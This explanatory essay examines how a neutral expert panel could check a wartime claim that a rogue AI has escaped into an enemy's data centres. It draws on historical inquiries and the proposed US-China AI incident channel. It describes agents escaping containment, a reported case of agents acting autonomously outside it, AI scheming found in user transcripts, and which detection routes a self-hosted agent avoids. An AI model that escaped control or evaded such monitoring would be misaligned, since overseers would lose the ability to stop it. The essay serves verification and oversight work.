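# How neutral experts could check a wartime claim that a rogue AI is loose

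## The claim, the parties and what has to be proved

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its authorised scope and that its operator can no longer stop. A capable enough system could copy itself to a computer across a border, so the state that first notices it may not be the state whose machines it occupies. In peacetime the first government would call the second, but in war the call would look like a ruse, because the caller would be asking its enemy to switch off its computers, which an attacker would want anyway. A neutral group of experts could examine the claim for both sides, but it would have to work from outside their networks. Neither side is likely to let strangers in, or to let them inspect an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), since anyone who has the weights can run the model.

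Suppose that State A and State B are at war. A sends B a message through the government of a neutral country, claiming that a rogue AI is spreading from computer to computer and is now running in three data centres on B's territory. A says B should disconnect all three within 24 hours, names the data centres and attaches some network records. B's officials notice that one of the three also runs the scheduling for their army's rail supply, and they cannot tell whether A knows this. B neither complies nor refuses, and the two governments agree to put the claim before a panel of experts from countries outside the war. The case is invented, and the analysis that follows is based on reasoning about it, not on an official procedure.

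A is the claimant, the belligerent that says it has detected a rogue AI. B is the recipient, and A's demand is the shutdown request. The panel is the neutral body. The host is the belligerent whose networks the AI occupies if the claim is true. According to A's message, the host is B, but it could just as well be A, and the neutral body's task changes a good deal depending on which of them it is.

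### Who can look inside

When B is the host, its engineers can examine the machines in the three data centres, but A and the neutral body cannot. A has only indirect evidence, from traffic that reached its own systems, from companies abroad, or from espionage that it will not want to explain. The neutral body therefore probably lacks a full account of how A found out. If B reports that it searched and found nothing, that does not settle the question. The AI may be absent or well hidden, B may have found it and prefer not to admit a weakness to an enemy, or the system may be B's own weapon. The neutral body can usefully tell B things that B cannot see from its own control rooms, such as whether the same activity has turned up in other countries and whether A's records are genuine.

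In a different version of the message, A says that the AI got loose in A's own networks and is attacking machines in B from there, and that B should take the three data centres offline before it gains a foothold. Only A can inspect the system, the computers it runs on and whatever A's engineers have done to stop it. The neutral body can observe only what leaves A's networks. B sees attacks arriving from enemy territory, which is also what it would see if A had ordered them. If B acted on a false claim, its data centres would be offline and A would have an excuse for its own attack. A also has to be ready for the obvious question of why it does not cut its own links instead. It might have an answer (the AI has spread to too many places, or the links carry traffic that A's hospitals need), but the neutral body should hear that answer before it looks at anything else.

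The AI might be in both countries' networks at once. The neutral body would then have to treat the message as two claims and examine each using the available evidence.

### Four propositions in one message

A's message reads like a single assertion. It contains four, and evidence for one of them may be worth very little for the others.

1. The activity is real.
2. An AI carries it out.
3. Nobody who directs it can stop it.
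4. It is present in the named networks.

It will often be easiest to prove that the activity is real. If something broke into computers in several countries, some of the victims will be in states outside the war and will have their own records.

An AI carries out an operation when it chooses the steps itself. A person who asks a chatbot for attack code and then runs it by hand is using the AI as a tool. Some cases fall in between, such as when a person approves one step in fifty, so the neutral body should fix its test before it sees the evidence. One workable test is whether the activity would continue if every person involved stopped typing.

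The proposition about control is the hardest of the four to prove, because it is a negative statement about people whom the neutral body may never meet. The neutral body first has to find out who the operator is. It might be A, B, a company in a third country, or a thief who copied the weights. "Stop" here means ending the activity with the means that operators normally have: terminating the system's processes, cancelling its passwords and keys, and closing the accounts that pay for its computing. B can always cut the power to a building, but that does not count as an operator's control over its system. If the operator uses the normal means and the activity ceases, the proposition is false. If the operator tries and fails, the proposition gains only some support, because an operator that pretends to try will also fail.

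Presence in the named networks is a separate matter from all of this, and I think it is the proposition most easily waved through.

Even if the rogue AI is real, A could be dishonest about which data centres it is in. A could detect it in two data centres and falsely list a third that schedules the trains. A neutral body that endorsed the claim as a whole would also endorse the false addition, so the claim must be proved separately for each data centre.

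An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to divide the claim into parts. Suppose the neutral body thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the activity is real. If it is real, there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI is carrying it out. If both are true, there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody can stop the AI, and if all three are true, there is an 80 per cent chance that it is in a particular data centre. Each part is likely given the ones before it, but the probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.40, so A's claim about that data centre is more likely false than true.

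### Five explanations for the same records

There are at least five possible explanations for the records that A attached. The table compares each one with the first three propositions. It leaves out location, which remains an open question even if there is a rogue AI.

| Explanation | Is the activity real? | Does an AI carry it out? | Can anyone who directs it stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI | Yes | Yes | No |
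| An AI directed by a state | Yes | Yes | Yes, that state |
| People using AI tools | Yes | No, people choose the steps | Yes, those people |
| An authorised system beyond its scope | Yes | Yes | Yes, its operator |
| Fabricated evidence | No, or not as described | Unknown | Unknown |

A rogue AI, a state's AI and an authorised system that has exceeded its instructions can all leave the same traces on a victim's computer. They differ in who controls the system and whether it is following orders, which the victim does not see. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has made this point about attacks between states. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, she argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under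 attack might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack.

After recent events, a strayed system is the explanation that comes to mind most readily. In July 2026 about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the agents were working towards a testing objective set by people, but acted autonomously once outside containment. Behaviour like that would satisfy the first two propositions, but it would not settle whether the operator could still have pulled the agents back, which is what distinguishes a strayed system from a rogue one.

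If B directs the AI, A is asking B to stop using a weapon and wrongly describing that weapon as a rogue AI. If A directs it, A's message is part of the attack. A third state might also be running the system and welcome the accusations between A and B.

A could invent its records outright, or take the records of an ordinary criminal break-in and alter the timing so that the work looks too fast for people. A's government could also present false evidence in good faith, because somebody else planted it or A's own software made it up. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. B will ask whether A is trying to trick it, but the neutral body has to keep that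 question separate from whether the claim is true. B loses the same three data centres if the false alarm was sent in good faith, and A may be telling the truth about the AI even if it would be glad to see B's railways stop.

Different explanations can also be true at different times. A state may launch an AI on Monday and lose control of it on Wednesday. A finding that the state controls the AI would be right on Tuesday but could mislead B by Thursday, so every finding needs a date.

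### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel that could carry a warning like A's. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Later that week Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The American statement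 is much the same but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, instead of "AI".

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent added that cooperation would not mean the two countries' interests always align. Read literally, "its models" covers a government that reports trouble with its own country's AI, which is close to the version of the case in which A is the host. It does not obviously cover a government that reports an AI in the other side's data centres and wants those data centres switched off, a message the other side would find much harder to accept.

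The leaders met again in Shenzhen, China, where the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit took place on 18 and 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). As reported, these are statements of principle that add no detail about how the incident channel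 would operate.

The public texts contain nothing on how a government would check an alert. The article in War on the Rocks notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has a verification or enforcement mechanism. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to become less opaque to each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

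Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote about the problem of assurance in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. In the passages that appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". He imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A faces the same problem when it is the host. It has to convince B that no order was given, but an order that was never given leaves no record to produce.

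Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline that officials could use to clarify whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. This could help a great deal, even without proof, if both governments want to avoid a war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly argues in The Straits Times that a notification mechanism could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, and that the two sides need only acknowledge that both are vulnerable, without first building strategic trust. The argument is much weaker once the two sides are fighting, because B then suspects A, and A has every reason to call the operation accidental whether or not it was.

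Direct lines also tend to fail when relations are at their worst. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. A and B would be unwise to rely on a channel they had set up in peacetime.

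Even a government that responds in good faith may not know enough to be useful. The usual model for the new channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987 to carry notifications about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that those notifications concern a state's own actions, so the sender has the facts. Private companies, however, run the most advanced AI research, and some of this year's intrusions came to light only because the companies reported themselves. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Chinese state has ample authority over companies but divides it among several agencies, and many of the most technically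 experienced people work in private institutes that cannot compel a company to show its internal logs.

A's government might sincerely declare that nobody can stop the AI when a company in A could stop it with one command and has not said so. The government might also deny an escape that A's companies have not yet reported to it. A letter from A's foreign ministry therefore proves little about whether the operator has lost control, and the neutral body will need evidence from the operator itself.

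## Setting up the neutral body: consent, mandate and members

An operator will not open its records in wartime just because a panel of experts asks, so A, B and whoever brings the two sides together first have to settle who requests the inquiry, whose consent it needs, what question it answers, who sits on the panel, what access the panel gets and who may cut its report. Governments have faced all of these choices before, in inquiries into mass graves, poison gas and an explosion that destroyed a car.

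### Who asks, and who has to agree

In April 1943 Germany announced that its troops had found the mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, in occupied Russia, and that the Soviet Union had murdered them. The claim was true, as Moscow admitted in 1990, but Germany made it to split its enemies. Marian Kukiel, defence minister of the Polish government in exile, wrote in *Communiqué of the Minister of National Defense* that Poles were used to German lies and understood the purpose of this announcement. But about 8,300 officers were missing and the Soviet government had never explained where they were, so his government asked the International Red Cross to send a delegation to the graves.

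The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss-based body that works on both sides of wars, replied on 20 April that it could not send experts even to help identify bodies unless all interested parties agreed, according to the history blog Researching Katyn (2013). A US congressional committee later found that the ICRC had asked Moscow for permission and been ignored. The Soviet Union broke off relations with the Polish government, and the ICRC never investigated.

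If the neutral body needs the consent of both belligerents, the one with something to hide can stop it by not answering. If A has invented its claim, it could also abuse the rule by proposing an inquiry, arguing over the terms until its 24 hours run out, and then announcing that B refused to cooperate.

One remedy is for states to consent in peacetime. The Geneva Conventions contained an enquiry procedure, but the lawyer Françoise Krill explains that the parties could block it at any time. Article 90 of a 1977 protocol to the Conventions therefore created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, whose authority states can accept in advance. According to an ICRC factsheet, a state that has accepted it can request an enquiry into another state that has. The United States and China have not accepted it, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The Commission may also lack the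 mandate to investigate a rogue AI, because it enquires into serious violations of the laws of war, and an AI's escape from its operator may not be one.

The Commission's first investigation came about differently, through an agreement with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). On 23 April 2017 an explosion wrecked an OSCE armoured vehicle in the part of Ukraine's Luhansk region that the government did not control, killing one member of the patrol and injuring two. Austria, which chaired the OSCE, had the organisation's secretary general send an independent forensic team and suggested using the Commission. The two organisations then signed a memorandum and a separate "Distinct Arrangement" for the inquiry, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. Two years earlier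 the Commission had offered its services elsewhere but could not act because the parties did not consent, according to the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018).

In Luhansk the victim, which was not a belligerent, commissioned the inquiry. The same could be done for A's claim if the supposed rogue AI has also broken into a hospital group or a cloud company in a country outside the war. That victim can hire investigators and give them its own records without asking A or B. Their inquiry could establish that the activity is real, and perhaps that an AI is carrying it out, but not what is running in B's data centres.

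The United Nations used another arrangement during the war between Iran and Iraq, working with the consent of one side. Iran first told the UN on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Iraq, when consulted about Iran's request for a mission, answered that the parties should carry out a recent Security Council resolution as a whole. Iran sent 15 more letters before any investigators came, according to its UN mission's *Annex to the letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002). In March 1984 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, decided that he had a duty to establish the facts and sent four specialists to Iran. Iran's consent was enough because the bombs and the patients were on its territory. The same arrangement would suit a case in which A is the host and invites the experts in, but it would not help them check a claim about machines in B unless B let them in.

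Ukraine did that in 2022. Russia claimed in October that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an explosive device that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and its inspectors visited three sites. On 3 November the agency reported that its evaluation so far showed no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials there. The case is encouraging because an innocent state cleared itself within days, but B would find this harder. The IAEA already inspected Ukrainian nuclear sites and knew what they should contain, while no inspectorate has a comparable record of B's data centres. Nuclear material also tends to leave traces that inspectors can swab for, whereas B could delete a program or move it to another building before the inspectors arrived. B would also have to show foreigners the computers that schedule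 its army's trains.

### What question the body answers

In 1943 the Poles made a limited request to the Red Cross. The diplomatic correspondent of The Times wrote that they had never wanted a judicial inquiry into who was responsible for the murders, according to the press report *Request Misunderstood*. They mainly hoped for help identifying the bodies and a general report on the graves. The limited scope made no difference to Moscow, because if the bodies were those of officers who had disappeared from Soviet camps, everyone would ask what had happened in the camps.

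Pérez de Cuéllar's specialists also had a narrow question. They were to determine, as far as possible, whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, what type and how extensively. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) gives their unanimous conclusion that aerial bombs had delivered chemical weapons in the areas they inspected. The agents were mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and tabun, a nerve agent. The specialists could not determine the extent of use in the time they had. Their conclusions do not name Iraq, although Iranian soldiers had told them the aircraft were Iraqi.

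The narrow answer was useful because it was hard to dispute. Within days, the UN Security Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984) took up the report. In May, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treated the team's work as conclusive proof of one attack, at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh on 13 March, and as substantial support for Iranian allegations of at least six others.

A second mission visited Iran from 26 February to 3 March 1986. It unanimously concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", mostly mustard gas and sometimes nerve gas, according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*. It also found that the attacks were continuing more intensely than before, despite the UN's appeals. The mission named Iraq as the user, which the 1984 conclusions had not done, but this did not stop the attacks.

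The 1984 team could identify a gas bomb without deciding who dropped it. A neutral body examining A's claim has to go further, because it cannot assess the proposition about control without forming a view on who the operator is. Its mandate can still exclude questions of blame, such as whether anyone broke the law or who should pay for the damage. B will find it easier to accept an inquiry that cannot end in a verdict against it.

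### Who sits on it

With no Red Cross inquiry at Katyn, Germany and the Soviet Union each held their own. Germany had the graves dug up until June 1943, with 12 Polish Red Cross representatives taking part. According to the Polish Red Cross, they exhumed 4,243 bodies, and 2,805 could be identified from belongings and decorations the Germans had secured. Germany also brought in an international commission of forensic doctors, nearly all from countries it occupied or was allied with. After the Red Army retook the area, the Soviet Special Commission reopened the graves and blamed Germany. All its members were Soviet, and one led the Soviet Red Cross organisation.

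Both commissions used qualified doctors. The one Germany picked was right about who killed the officers and the Soviet one was wrong, but nobody could have told this from the membership lists. The 1952 commission on germ warfare in Korea raised similar doubts about who had chosen its members. Even a true finding is of little use to B if it comes from a panel that one side controls, because B can't tell it from a false one.

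The pressure on members also continued after they had signed. Ferdynand Goetel, a Polish writer who had visited the graves, testified at the 1952 congressional hearings published as *The Katyn Forest Massacre*. He said an investigator in Soviet-controlled Poland had offered to leave him in peace if he signed a statement that the Germans had held him at Katyn by force and had committed the massacre. Goetel refused. A congressman added that the commission's Bulgarian member had since changed his story. Experts who live within reach of A or B, or have family there, could face the same choice.

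The four specialists of 1984 came from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland. They served in a personal capacity, though all worked for their own country's army or defence ministry. That was sensible, because few civilians knew how to take apart an unexploded gas bomb. The bomb fuses carried instructions in Spanish, and one of the specialists was a Spanish colonel. This need not have affected his work, but it shows that neutrality towards the two belligerents is not enough, because an expert's own country may have supplied the weapon.

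This problem is worse for AI. The people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access, and most of the companies are American or Chinese. An engineer from a neutral country who is paid by a company in A is not neutral for this purpose. The neutral body could question such engineers as witnesses, but it should give votes only to people whose income does not depend on the result.

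### What access it gets

The 1984 team spent six days in Iran and saw what Iran showed it. On 14 March its members watched Iranian volunteers remove the fuse from an unexploded bomb and draw off the liquid. The team packed the samples itself, then had one delivered to a Swedish laboratory, one to a Swiss laboratory, and a third placed in safe custody in Switzerland. Both laboratories found mustard gas, although the Swedish laboratory put it at more than 98 per cent of the sample and the Swiss at just under 90.

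The origin of the tabun sample was less well documented. On 18 March, the day before they left, the specialists received a liquid that Iranian soldiers had reportedly collected from a bomb near Jofeir. They asked to see parts of the bomb, but the Iranians answered that there was no time to bring them. The laboratories again agreed on the substance, but their tests could not establish where it came from. To link it to an attack, the team relied on the soldiers' account and on six patients whose symptoms fitted a nerve agent. This evidence makes the finding credible, but plainly less secure than the finding on mustard gas, and the conclusions list both agents without noting this difference.

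The UN later sent one of the specialists, Manuel Dominguez, to examine Iranian patients in European hospitals. He reported that mustard gas, and possibly hydrogen cyanide, had injured them, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*. Neither belligerent controlled those hospitals, which makes them a good model for examining traces found outside the warring countries. But Dominguez had to rely mostly on the patients' accounts of how the attacks had happened.

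Delay also made claims of cyanide use harder to check. The 1986 mission recorded several such claims from Iran, but some victims had died quickly, and others had no symptoms left when they reached an infirmary, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. Records of computer activity can disappear just as fast, since many systems overwrite them on a schedule. A promise of access next week is therefore of little use unless whoever holds the records also agrees to stop deleting them immediately.

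### Who may cut the report

The 1984 specialists wrote their report after returning to Geneva, and Pérez de Cuéllar sent it to the Security Council with his own covering note. This kept the drafting away from both belligerents. In the Luhansk case, the OSCE published the *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* but not the full report, so readers had to trust that the summary was fair.

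A and B will both insist on some right to remove secrets from the report. B might reasonably want to hide which army units use a data centre, but it should not be able to remove the finding that the AI is there. The parties can agree in advance on a list of protected subjects, such as military locations and unrepaired security flaws, and let a member of the neutral body decide whether a passage is covered. Companies also have secrets to protect, and outside evaluators such as METR at OpenAI have had to work under agreed terms of access.

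The neutral body also needs a way to complain without revealing what it has seen. The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) describes one. The ICRC normally speaks to a belligerent in confidence, but when the talks are going badly it may say so in public, without disclosing their content, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. The neutral body could likewise announce that B had withdrawn access on Tuesday, or that A had declined to answer a question, without disclosing anything more.

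### The attribution body that states never created

Cyberattacks pose a similar problem in peacetime, and there have been several proposals for a standing institution to deal with it. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a report from RAND, an American think tank, proposed a global consortium of technical and policy experts that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish who was responsible. Governments would not be members, since a state that might be guilty should not help to write the finding. In the same year, Microsoft called for an independent organisation, modelled on the IAEA, to share evidence about attacks by states. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva, has documented attacks and helped their victims since 2019, but governments do not have to answer its questions.

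States have not built the body that RAND described. Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt, two international lawyers, concluded in 2020 that states with strong cyber capabilities showed little interest in one. A government with good intelligence can already identify many attackers, and it would have to expose its sources to convince a panel. It also wants to choose when to accuse, and it may be attacking others. A and B would have all of these reasons for reluctance in wartime. But B, unlike a peacetime government, has received a demand with a deadline and cannot check all of it alone, which gives it an incentive to accept a neutral body.

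Private investigators already do much of this work, but they are poor substitutes for a neutral body because the recipient has to accept the judge as well as the evidence. In 2013, for example, the American security company Mandiant linked a long series of computer break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army and published technical details that others could check. China rejected the finding, and B would probably reject one from a company in A. Private investigators would still make good witnesses for a neutral body. They can begin within hours, and competition between them can expose mistakes.

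### Today's candidates

No existing organisation is ready to take A's claim, and they fall short in different ways.

| Candidate | Mandate | Forensic skill | Dependence on a belligerent's companies | Acceptability to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses published research outside the military field | Strong scientists, no investigation team | Low as a body, varies by member | Fair, though the United States opposed its appointment |
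| Network of national AI institutes | Shares methods for testing models | High for testing, less proven for break-ins | High, companies grant access voluntarily | Poor if a belligerent's own institute takes part |
| Non-profit evaluators | Whatever a client or funder agrees to | High, with recent incident work | High, for access to models and records | Poor if based in a belligerent |
| Red Cross (ICRC) | Protects war victims, does not run inquiries | High for human remains, little for AI | Low | Good |
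| Proposed federated monitor | Watches for early signs of lost control | High on paper | Low by design, except for private data | Unknown, it does not exist |

The UN panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its scientists could help choose the neutral body's members or explain a finding to other governments, but the panel, which summarises research once a year, cannot examine server records overnight.

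The national institutes are closer to the technical work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's institute tests advanced models before release, with a level of access that no other independent body has achieved. But that access depends on the companies' goodwill, and the institutes cannot compel anyone to provide data. They also belong to governments, so if A is the United States, its institute cannot serve as a neutral expert. China was not among the network's founding members. Institutes from countries outside the war could still lend staff.

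METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have more freedom than a government office. Bollinger and colleagues regard them as close models for a new monitoring organisation, arguing that they work with companies and governments without being captured by either. That independence would be much harder to maintain in a war. An evaluator in California that relies on American companies for access will look like part of the American side to Beijing, even if its staff are honest.

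The ICRC has the best standing with belligerents, and it protects that standing by staying out of inquiries. Under its 2005 guidelines, it will not act as a commission of inquiry, but it may help set one up if all the parties ask. It would do so by proposing qualified people from outside the ICRC, provided this does not damage its neutrality or its other work. This could help A and B, which may otherwise not agree on even one member.

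The federated monitor is the only candidate in the table designed with loss of control in mind. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, propose an international body that would collect signs of AI systems exceeding their authority, mostly from public sources. Governments, AI institutes, universities and individual analysts would all contribute, so no single state would control the findings. The paper estimates the body would need about 50 million dollars over its first two to three years. The money should come mainly from foundations in several regions, with limits on any one funder and no company money passed through intermediaries.

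As designed, though, this body would not do the job. Bollinger and colleagues explicitly exclude incident response and note that monitoring comes too late once an agent is effectively unstoppable, which is what A says has happened. The monitor would also have no power to demand private records and would attract spies. Its main contribution could be observations from before the war. If it had recorded how a model behaved in several countries in March, A would find it harder to invent a history for that model in June.

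The most workable choice is probably a panel picked for each case from a list drawn up in advance. The UN moved in this direction after its Iran-Iraq missions. In 1987 the General Assembly backed investigations by the Secretary-General into chemical and biological weapons, and he keeps lists of experts and laboratories for them. A similar list for AI could draw on institutes, evaluators and universities. On the day of a claim, the Secretary-General or a neutral government could strike off everyone with ties to the belligerents. The 1984 team took eight days from arriving in Tehran to finishing its report, so a panel that still had to find members, a contract and a laboratory could not help B within 24 hours.

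### Minimum terms

A and B do not have to trust each other to sign a short agreement. It should contain at least these terms:

1. Either belligerent can start the inquiry, and so can a victim outside the war. The neutral body begins with outside evidence at once, even if the other side has not replied.
2. The body answers the four propositions separately for each named data centre and gives the date and hour to which each answer applies. "We cannot tell" is a permitted answer.
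3. The body may identify the operator but does not rule on guilt or compensation.
4. No voting member is a citizen of a belligerent or its ally, or has income from a company whose model or computers are in question. Each side may reject a fixed number of names, and neither may appoint anyone.
5. Both sides stop deleting the listed records when the inquiry opens. The agreement names the records, who holds them and for how long.
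6. Two teams in different countries analyse identical copies of the evidence and write up their results before they compare them. A third copy stays sealed.
7. The parties may ask for cuts only on protected subjects agreed in advance. Every cut stays visible in the text, and nobody outside the body may change a finding.
8. The body may announce publicly that a party has refused or withdrawn access.
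9. Members write and sign the report outside both belligerents' territory, and any member may attach a dissent. A neutral state offers them and their families residence afterwards if they need it.
10. The claimant pays the costs in advance unless a neutral funder does. Under the Fact-Finding Commission's rules the accused party repays up to half, according to the ICRC, but other arrangements are possible, and B is unlikely to sign if it must help pay for a false alarm.
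11. The body delivers a first answer before the deadline in the shutdown request, and the claimant extends the deadline if it has delivered its own evidence late.

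## Gathering evidence from outside the networks

Companies and victims outside the war may hold records that neither A nor B controls, and the neutral body can request those records on the first day. How much they hold depends on what the AI had to obtain from other people's systems to run.

### What a running agent needs

The paper in which Bollinger and colleagues proposed the federated monitor also goes through what an AI agent needs: computing power, a model to query, memory, tools, accounts and usually money. A cybersecurity director told them that a system with the most advanced capabilities needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models), and that some designs need 72 or more. Whoever owns the GPUs can see that they are running. The owner may be a cloud company, but if A's claim is true, it is the operator of B's data centres.

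The model only produces text. A second program, called the harness, splits the task into steps, sends each step to the model and acts on the reply. The two programs can run in different countries. If an inference provider (a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them) hosts the model, it receives a request for every step of the agent's reasoning.

The agent also keeps notes on its progress, perhaps in a database at a hosting company. It uses websites, email and code repositories (online stores of shared software), which log their visitors and often require an account. Payments leave records with banks and card companies, but the sums can be small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, for about 75 dollars. A cloud company would hardly notice a charge that small, and an agent that runs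 on machines it has broken into pays nothing.

What an outsider can see depends on where these parts run. When a business runs an agent in its own cloud account, almost all the records stay with the business and its suppliers. When a software vendor builds the agent into a product, the vendor sees what it does for every customer, while each customer sees only its own share. When the harness runs on one machine and the model runs at an inference provider, a network operator can observe the connections between them. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware needs no provider, and outsiders see only what it does to them.

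### The inference provider as an observation point

The cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to inference providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Few companies can run the most advanced models for customers, so an agent that depends on one has to send its reasoning to them, even if it behaves like an ordinary user in every other way.

A network operator between the agent and the provider can see which machine connected, when, and how much data passed, but encryption hides the content. Many legitimate developers produce the same kind of traffic, so only unusual scale or timing stands out. The provider may be able to see the requests, the replies, the account and the payer. However, some providers let business customers turn off this logging and have stored records deleted, so the neutral body should first ask the provider to preserve its records.

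Evidence about control is scarce outside the host's networks, but the provider's records could show whether a person was still sending the agent instructions. If the account belongs to the operator, the operator can cancel the access key while the neutral body watches whether the activity on the victims' systems stops. If it continues, the agent may have another model to query, or it may never have used that account. If the agent opened the account with stolen card details, the provider can close it but the operator can't.

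A single provider may have only part of the evidence. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warn that attackers already spread their steps over several models and vendors. In a war between the United States and China, the neutral body would also be asking one side's companies for evidence against the other side.

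The more basic problem is that the AI may not need an inference provider. A says that it copied itself into B's data centres, and if it took its weights along, it can run there without querying anyone. Several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed played down locally run models, and one engineer said that those on consumer hardware costing under 5,000 dollars were "really not that smart". But a data centre may have all the GPUs that an advanced model needs. Inference providers are therefore a good place to look for many agents but possibly useless for finding the one A describes, so a lack of evidence from them would not clear B.

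### Twelve traces and what experts made of them

Bollinger and colleagues built two threat models from the literature and their 14 interviews, which covered fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation. In one model, an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources by itself, which is close to A's claim. In the other, an institution deploys an AI legitimately and the system gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers list twelve traces that such systems might leave, and rate how feasible each is to observe and how much it would help detection.

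| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the goal requires | High | High |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, high with regulatory access | High |
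| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code, leaked keys and unapproved AI use | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security standing of software vendors | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in choosing domain names, wording and cloud companies | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that a human attacker would be unlikely to make | Medium | Medium |
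| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

The easiest traces to collect are of little use for checking A's claim. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents of AI scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared between October 2025 and March 2026. Those transcripts show conversations and commands that users saw, so they would not reveal a program hidden in a data centre. The fifth trace, unexpected connections or copies, is almost exactly what A alleges, but it has the lowest feasibility rating in the table unless a regulator can open closed records.

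The judgement on behaviour is based on only three of the interviews. All three experts doubted that timing could reliably distinguish an autonomous AI from people using AI. An agent can work at an ordinary pace, and one expert thought its timing might be no different even if it wasn't trying to hide. They had more confidence in the output as evidence. For example, an AI might disguise a whole program, while a human attacker with limited time might disguise one function. An AI might also attack a trivial target with the skill of a state's best hackers. One expert added that people often buy stolen passwords on criminal markets, whereas an AI that does everything itself would leave no trace there.

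These signs work best for telling a rogue AI from a criminal who wants to save effort. In a war, the alternative explanation is often a state, which has the staff to be thorough and doesn't need to buy anything on a criminal market. Output patterns may still help show that an AI is carrying out the activity, but a state's AI would be just as thorough as a rogue one.

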